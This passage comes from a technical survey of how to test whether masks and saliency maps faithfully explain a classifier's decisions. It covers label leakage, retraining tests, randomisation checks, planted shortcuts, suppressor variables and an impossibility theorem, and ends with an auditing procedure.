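Jethani and colleagues looked for this leakage in heart recordings, photographs of the retina and hospital discharge notes. They gave the correct label to seven common methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME and FastSHAP. On all three datasets, many of these methods selected parts of the input that predicted the label better than the full input did. Some of this improvement could come from error in the predictor. To estimate how much, they also ran methods that never receive the label, whose selections can't beat the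 full input on average except through such error. Those selections beat the full input by a smaller margin, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

Using F's predicted class instead of the correct label removes the advantage on average, but a mask can still make the predicted class look too certain for a particular patient. If F gives a 52% chance of death, a mask that shows only the bad signs may make it look like 80%. A doctor who reads only the highlighted passages would miss the signs in the patient's favour.

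To avoid masks that give away the answer, distribution-aware methods compare F's whole output before and after masking and prefer masks that change it little. In tests with the predicted class, the best distribution-aware method had the highest score on the retina photographs. On the heart recordings, the best one was almost level with the best of the other methods, and on the notes it was slightly behind, so the theoretical advantage doesn't guarantee better explanations.

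The loss of Grimm and colleagues already has this property, because raising a probability from 52% to 80% would increase the loss by about 0.2. The same change would lower Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

### What a frozen network prevents

Grimm and colleagues keep F frozen, so it can't learn that a visible left corner means "cat". This rules out using the corners as a code for the answer. A mask lowers the loss only if F already responds in the right way to the resulting mixed input.

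Masks can still exploit responses that F already has. They can form adversarial patterns, although random replacements make this harder. They can also exploit shape. Suppose F recognises an aeroplane by its outline, and a photograph shows a large aeroplane against a plain sky. A mask could keep a small, aeroplane-shaped patch of sky and replace its surroundings with something darker. F might classify the image as an aeroplane from the patch's outline, and the mask would keep fewer pixels than if it kept the real aeroplane. The mask would then be encoding the answer without any training of F, though none of the experiments described here shows a case of this.

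A frozen F can even allow marginal encoding, depending on the values that replace hidden features. Suppose F outputs a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, and the input is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0. If hidden features are replaced with zeros, hiding c changes nothing, so the best mask keeps only b and hides c, even though the output depends on b only because c = 0. If they are replaced with random coin flips, hiding both a and c gives the wrong output a quarter of the time. With squared error and mask values of either 0 or 1, the best mask then keeps c as well for any β below 0.75.

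The loss also discourages a mask network from learning class templates only by penalizing the components they keep needlessly. A template reveals the class to people and to any network trained on the masks, but not to F. Under the definition of Puli and colleagues, with F's predicted class as the label, a template encodes whenever the visible values leave some doubt about that class. Whether the newsgroup masks encode depends on how clearly the few listed words that occur in an article reveal its topic.

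Templates would explain why the masks of Grimm and colleagues followed F's output more than the individual input, but the pattern doesn't prove encoding. If F uses the same features for every deer, faithful masks will also look alike for every deer. Grimm and colleagues also judged the pattern by looking at printed masks rather than measuring it.

Training a small classifier on the masks alone would show how much they reveal about F's output. High accuracy wouldn't be enough to show a problem, because a mask that keeps exactly the strokes of a 7 has the shape of a 7 and so reveals the digit, as do the visible pixels. The mask is a problem only if it reveals more about the output than those pixels do.

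Freezing F gives less protection if the mask network trains on the correct labels instead of F's outputs. The mask network can then do part of the predicting, which may be why the solubility model improved when masked. There is no protection if F trains along with the masks, as in the self-explaining networks of Bassan and colleagues.

### Training a new network on masked images

Some researchers judge masks by training a new network on the masked images, reasoning that a good mask should leave enough of an image to classify it. Lee and Chang (2021) take this approach in *Attribution Mask*. They compute how strongly each pixel affects the score of the correct class, turn these effects into a mask with values from 0 to 1, and multiply the image by it. They then repeat the process on the masked image.

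They first tested the masks on F itself. With no further training, one F's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.5% on the original images to 98.2% after two rounds of masking and 99.8% after seven. They then masked all the training and test images and trained seven new networks on them. These networks scored 83.3% to 95.1% on ordinary images and 99.1% to 100% on masked ones.

Lee and Chang conclude that their masks filter out what is irrelevant to the label. But they used the test images' correct labels to make the masks for those images, so leakage is a simpler explanation. One F misclassified about a sixth of the ordinary test images. With masks made from that F, the best of the new networks scored 100.0%, compared with 95.1% without masks. An F that makes so many mistakes could hardly have produced masks this good if the correct class hadn't been supplied for each image.

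The masks may also remove some distracting background, but the experiment doesn't distinguish this effect from leakage. As a control, one could make the test masks for a randomly chosen class. If the new network then predicts that class, it is getting the label from the mask. One could also make the test masks for the class that F predicts. If accuracy then drops to about F's own level, the extra accuracy came from the labels.

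Similar problems affect ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues that removes the features an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy drops. *Have We Learned to Explain?* points out that the new network can learn to predict the label from the pattern of removed features. This can happen even with a perfect mask. If the mask removes exactly the strokes of a 7 and fills them with grey, the new network can learn to recognize the grey 7. Accuracy then stays high, so the mask gets a poor score even though it picked the right features.

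ROAR can also give a bad mask a good score. In the example with three coins, removing a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 leaves nothing that predicts the label. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR therefore gives this mask its best possible score, although the mask never shows c.

Retraining is safer when every example gets the same mask. *Dropout Feature Ranking* trained new networks on the same top-ranked columns for every patient, so the choice of columns couldn't reveal which patients had died.

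## Testing whether masks show what a network relies on

Even a mask that reveals nothing about the answer can mislead readers about what F relies on. When two features carry the same evidence, as with the seals, the mask may keep only one.

Suppose F(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two features, and the input is (1, 1), so the original output is 1. With zeros as the replacement, squared error as D and β = 0.4, the loss is

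(1 − max(m₁, m₂))² + 0.2 × (m₁ + m₂)

Only the larger mask value affects the output, so the smaller one should be 0. Raising the larger value, m, reduces the error at a rate of 2(1 − m) and increases the size term at a rate of 0.2. These rates are equal at m = 0.9, so the best mask is either (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9), with a loss of 0.19. Their average, (0.45, 0.45), has a loss of 0.48.

The starting point determines which of the two masks training finds. From (0.51, 0.5), F's output responds only to m₁, which rises at a net rate of 0.78, while the size term lowers m₂. A mask network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a small early lead can make it keep the first feature for every input. The second feature then looks unused, although F would give the same output from that feature alone. The best mask would also be (0.9, 0) if F were simply x₁.

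Searching for the smallest destroying region reveals both features. With a price of 0.2 for each hidden component, the quantity to minimise is

0.2 × (2 − m₁ − m₂) + max(m₁, m₂)

Hiding nothing gives 1. Hiding one feature gives 1.2, because the other still keeps the output at 1. Hiding both gives 0.4, so the best mask hides both.

A destroying mask has the opposite blind spot, as with the bicycle wheels, and may always hide the same one of two features that F needs. Computing both masks separates the cases:

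| F(x) | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| max(x₁, x₂) | Either feature | Both features |
| min(x₁, x₂) | Both features | Either feature |
| x₁ | The first feature | The first feature |

This works only if the penalty for hiding each feature is low enough. Suppose ten features all carried the same evidence and the penalty were 0.2 per feature. Hiding all ten would add a penalty of 2 but remove an output of only 1, so the best destroying mask would hide nothing, and all ten features would look unimportant.

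### Hiding what the mask keeps

The faithfulness tests that need the least compute hide features and measure how F's output changes. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applies the two usual versions to a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts. The deletion test hides the highest-ranked tokens and measures how far the predicted probability changes. The insertion test starts with those tokens hidden, restores them, and measures whether the prediction recovers.

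The deletion and insertion tests suit different kinds of mask. For max(x₁, x₂) when both inputs are 1, a mask that keeps only x₁ is a correct sufficient mask, but it fails the deletion test because hiding x₁ leaves the output at 1. It passes a version of the insertion test in which only x₁ is visible. Passing insertion and failing deletion is therefore a sign that the features are redundant, and doesn't make the mask wrong.

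Neither F nor the mask network needs retraining for these tests. However, the mask network was trained on F's responses to one replacement, so testing it with that replacement mostly measures how well training went. A stricter test uses new inputs, a different replacement and a control. A mask from another picture, compared at equal area, is a better control than randomly scattered pixels, which disturb a picture differently from a compact region.

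The main weakness of this test is that masked inputs are out of distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the average color, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Since deleting random pixels lowers accuracy this much, a steep fall is no evidence that a method chose the right pixels.

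### Hiding features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR, the retraining test mentioned earlier, to deal with this problem. New networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels chosen at random and replaced still reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the information remained in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs. For each ranking, they either replaced the top 10% to 90% of pixels in every training and test picture, or kept those pixels and replaced the rest. They trained five networks on each of the 540 resulting datasets, for a total of 2,700.

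Removing the pixels ranked highest by three common methods lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. The methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through F. They also did no better than an edge detector, which does not use F. Two methods that combine 15 noisy gradient maps, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than random selection.

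Researchers have also used ROAR to test learned masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to several kinds of per-example mask on CIFAR-10, including those of Fong and colleagues and of Schulz and colleagues. Removing the pixels these masks marked lowered accuracy, whereas removing those marked by integrated gradients did not lower it until 70% of the pixels were gone. The masks of Fong and colleagues scored slightly higher than the paper's own, but smoothing the paper's masks closed the gap.

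If smoothing alone can raise a method's score, small differences between methods mean little. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps, probably because a smooth map removes whole regions, while a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels that a new network can use to infer what is missing. ROAR also has the encoding problem described earlier, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) acknowledges.

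A more basic objection is that the new network isn't F. Suppose F recognises polar bears by the snow, and a faithful mask marks the snow. A new network trained without the snow learns to recognise the bears themselves, so accuracy stays high and the mask scores badly even though it is correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a feature's importance until every copy is gone, so they remove features in several steps. But shortcuts are usually redundant with the real object, so ROAR is least reliable when a network relies on a shortcut, which is the case that matters most in an audit.

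F doesn't change in this test, so one mask network can supply the masks for all the training and test pictures. But that network's β fixes roughly how much it hides, and its mask values don't rank the pixels, so each removal level needs its own mask network. Testing five levels would take five mask networks and, with five repeats at each level, 25 new classifiers.

### Randomising the examined network

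If a map stays the same when F's weights change, it can't be showing what F has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced F's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

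Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. For a network trained on shuffled labels, it still marked most of the digit in a picture of a 0.

Judging maps by eye is risky, as the results for integrated gradients show. A bird's outline was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the signed scores had lost all correlation with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers changed. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector's output looks strikingly like some published maps.

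A method can fail the test without ignoring F. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. It marked the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained network differed clearly from its maps for a random one.

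The trained mask network receives only x, so randomising F's weights does not change its masks. The test therefore requires training a new mask network on the randomised F. Adebayo and colleagues randomised one large classifier in 17 stages. Training a new mask network at each stage, with the 100,000 updates each that Grimm and colleagues used for digits, would take 1.7 million updates.

The method could also pass this test for a trivial reason. A network with random weights may give almost the same output for every picture. Any mask then preserves the output, so only the size term matters and the best mask is empty. An empty mask differs greatly from the original mask, but that difference doesn't show whether the original was right. Training F on shuffled labels makes a better test because F then still gives confident and varied answers, at least on its training pictures.

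Changing F should change the masks more than retraining the mask network on the same F from different starting weights does, so both differences need to be measured. If the masks still outline objects after F no longer contains any learned information about them, the outlines come from the mask network. This is a real possibility when half of the mask network is pretrained, as in Dabkowski and Gal's design.

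### Planting a shortcut

The tests so far have no correct answer to compare the mask with. Researchers can create one by planting a shortcut, as Grimm and colleagues did with clouds and tanks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

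They first checked that each network had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that the network assigned to other classes, added the tag, and measured the share that it now assigned to the tagged class. They considered a network to rely on the tag if this share was above 85%. Control networks had to stay below 10% for every shortcut.

They then compared each explanation of a tagged picture with a reference map that marked only the tag. Scores near 0 mean no similarity, and they describe scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad in this table averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture:

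| Method | Hand X-rays, F relies on tag | Hand X-rays, F ignores tag | Dogs, F relies on tag | Dogs, F ignores tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps resembled the tag even when the network ignored it, so testing only networks that relied on the tag would make the methods look better than they are. For dogs, plain gradients matched the tag better when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless a control network's map leaves the tag out.

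The reference map may also be incomplete, because a network that follows the tag in more than 85% of cases may still use the bones as well. A map that marks both could then be more accurate than one that marks only the tag. De Cao and colleagues' counting task avoids this problem by limiting what F can do internally, but few tasks allow that.

These were gradient methods, and learned masks may do better or worse. Testing a mask network this way requires two examined networks, one trained with the tag and one without, and a separate mask network for each. One would then compare the two mask networks' average mask values over the tag.

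### Shortcuts nobody suspected

An auditor rarely knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues simulate this by computing explanations only for pictures without the tag, then comparing the maps from the network that relies on the tag with those from a control network. If the maps were very similar, they could not alert the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods can't reveal an unknown tag.

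This measure supports that conclusion less clearly than they suggest. For three of the four methods, similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed. Whether the auditor could learn anything from the difference depends on how much the maps of two control networks differ from each other, and the published scores don't include that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for unknown shortcuts and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective.

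Their experiment with people is more convincing. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They told one group that the classifier might rely on something irrelevant. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, not warned | Classifier with shortcut, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Classifier with shortcut, warned |
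| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad maps lowered the classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Only participants who were warned and saw how much the classifier depended on named concepts, such as stripes, clearly rejected it.

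Maps for many pictures might help more, since Lapuschkin and colleagues found the unsuspected blue borders by clustering heatmaps. Mask networks may have another advantage if the replacements for hidden areas come from the training data. Suppose 10% of training pictures have a tag in one corner that covers 2% of the picture. With β = 5, keeping that corner visible adds 0.1 to the loss. If hiding it inserts a tag one time in ten, and each inserted tag adds 3 to the cross-entropy, hiding it adds 0.3 on average, so the loss is lower when the corner stays visible.

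The best mask would then keep the corner even in pictures without a tag, and the corner would stand out in the average mask. If F ignored the tag, the mask would hide the corner. Zeros or blur wouldn't have this effect, because they never introduce a tag. This is only a prediction from the loss, but the planted-tag setup would be a good way to test it.

A blurred background is a harder shortcut for a mask to reveal. A mask marks where F needs the original pixels, so it might keep the background, but it can't show that F relies on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues found that the gradient methods also struggled with this shortcut, even when the researchers knew about it.

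### Features that help without predicting the label

A faithful mask can include features that have no connection with the label, although people often read it as a list of features that do. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen. Let the label z be 1 or −1, and let u be a random disturbance independent of z. The two features are x₁ = z + u and x₂ = u. On its own, x₂ predicts the label no better than chance, but F(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

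A mask can keep it almost in full. Suppose u has mean 0 and variance 1, both labels are equally common, and the replacements are whole training examples. With squared error and β = 0.4, a fixed mask has the average loss

2(1 − m₁)² + 2(m₁ − m₂)² + 0.2 × (m₁ + m₂)

The middle term is the disturbance that fails to cancel when the two mask values differ. The best mask is (0.9, 0.85).

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Haufe and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't mark a feature as important unless the feature is statistically associated with the label. Gradients, Shapley values, LIME and the deletion test all break this rule.

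Whether that is a fault depends on what we want to know. If we change the age in a patient's record but not the blood pressure, F's output changes, so F relies on age in the sense that matters for an audit of F. But we can't conclude that age is a risk factor, or that F treats older patients as more likely to be ill. If a patient actually grew older, their blood pressure would change too, and F's output might stay the same.

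The rule is also too strict as a general definition of importance. When two switches control one hall lamp, knowing the position of only one may not help you predict whether the lamp is on, even though the two positions together determine it. A simple precaution is to check whether each feature the mask keeps predicts the label on its own. A feature that doesn't may be a suppressor or part of a combination, and further tests are needed before calling it a predictor.

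Suppressors also affect benchmark scores, because a benchmark that defines the correct answer as the features associated with the label can penalize a method for correctly marking a suppressor that F uses. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses this definition and finds that many popular methods perform poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the approach to images and finds that popular methods often fail to significantly outperform random maps and edge detectors.

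The same confusion occurs in Hooker and colleagues' validation of ROAR. They made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and ranked the other 12 at the top, the worst possible order. Deleting features in that order quickly ruined the original model's accuracy, but retrained models stayed accurate until 75% of the features were gone. They take this as evidence that retraining gives the right result and deletion without retraining gives the wrong one.

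But all 16 features contained the same random disturbance, so the 12 were suppressors. The model was fitted by least squares, which generally gives such features weight to cancel the disturbance. Deletion therefore correctly showed that this model relied on them. ROAR's result was also correct, but it showed that a new model could manage without them.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some widely used methods can't reliably show how F behaves near a given input. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

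- *Completeness:* the scores add up to F's output on the input minus its average output on a reference set, called the baseline.
- *Linearity:* if F is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that F comes from a rich family of functions, such as ordinary neural networks, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood.

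Now suppose someone sees only a feature's score and must decide between two descriptions of F near the input, such as "flat" and "rising". Let the sensitivity be the worst-case probability of recognising a rising F, and the specificity the worst-case probability of recognising a flat one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

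The reason is easy to see with one feature. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. Completeness forces the score to be 1, whatever F does in between. The table adds the best mask for each F, with zeros as the replacement, squared error and β = 0.4:

| F between 0 and 1 | F just below the input | Score | Best mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises steadily to 1 | Rising | 1 | 0.8 |
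| Rises to 2 at 0.5, then falls to 1 | Falling | 1 | 0.24 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | Flat | 1 | 0.45 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, drops to 0 at 0.75, returns to 1 | Rising | 1 | 0.45 |

A worst-case guarantee may be too strict a requirement, since trained networks might not behave like the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could show if F responds to small changes in a feature, and in which direction. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

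The theorem doesn't cover learned masks, because they aren't complete. Mask values stay between 0 and 1 however large F's output is, so they can't add up to a difference in output. The theorem does cover the exact Shapley values that FastSHAP learns to approximate. Bilodeau and colleagues list Fong and Vedaldi's masks among the methods that often work better in practice, but say nobody has established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

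Masks can still be unreliable for this purpose, even though the theorem doesn't cover them. The last two rows of the table have the same best mask, although F is flat near the input in one and steep in the other. A mask depends on how F behaves between the input and the replacement, so it can't show what a small change to the input would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running F on changed inputs. Suppose F's output changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in a feature, and the question is whether the output moves by at least 0.01 when the feature changes by up to 0.05. By their formula, n random trials detect such a movement with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five trials, with no false positives. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, they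 estimate that a detection probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials. Masks can reduce this number by suggesting which features to change.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a suspected shortcut, such as a hospital tag:

1. *State the claim before looking at more masks.* "F assigns X-rays to the youngest group because of the tag" is something one can test, while "F attends to the corner" is too vague.
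2. *Vary β, the replacement and the random seed.* Trying three values of β, two replacements and three seeds in every combination takes 18 mask networks. Changing one setting at a time from a default takes only six, though it can miss effects that need two changes at once.
3. *Compute destroying masks as well as sufficient ones.* A feature that sufficient masks never keep may still be a redundant feature that F uses.
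4. *Check the masks on new inputs.* Record how often F's answer survives masking, and compare this with borrowed masks of the same area.
5. *Run a control network.* Train the same design on data in which the tag is equally common in every class, then train a mask network on it in the same way. If its masks also keep the tag, the method may favour tags for some other reason.
6. *Change the input and run F.* Remove the tag from pictures that have it and add it to pictures that don't. As a comparison, add a plain patch of the same size in the same place.

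In step 2, a feature that the masks keep under every setting is a good candidate for the final step. If the masks keep a feature with some seeds but not others, it may be interchangeable with another feature, which the destroying masks can help to show. If they keep a feature with only one replacement, the reason may be that keeping it prevents something this replacement introduces from affecting F's output.

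Retraining F can also change the masks, because two equally accurate versions of F can rely on different features, especially when those features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A finding from one trained F may therefore not hold for the next version.

The last step matters most because it tests F directly. If adding the tag moves 87 of 100 X-rays into the youngest group and adding a plain patch moves three, F responds to the tag, even if no mask marked it. If both move about 87, the cause is more likely the covered area or the edge of the patch. If neither has much effect on a varied set of pictures, then even if the masks clearly marked the tag, the claim fails for those pictures.
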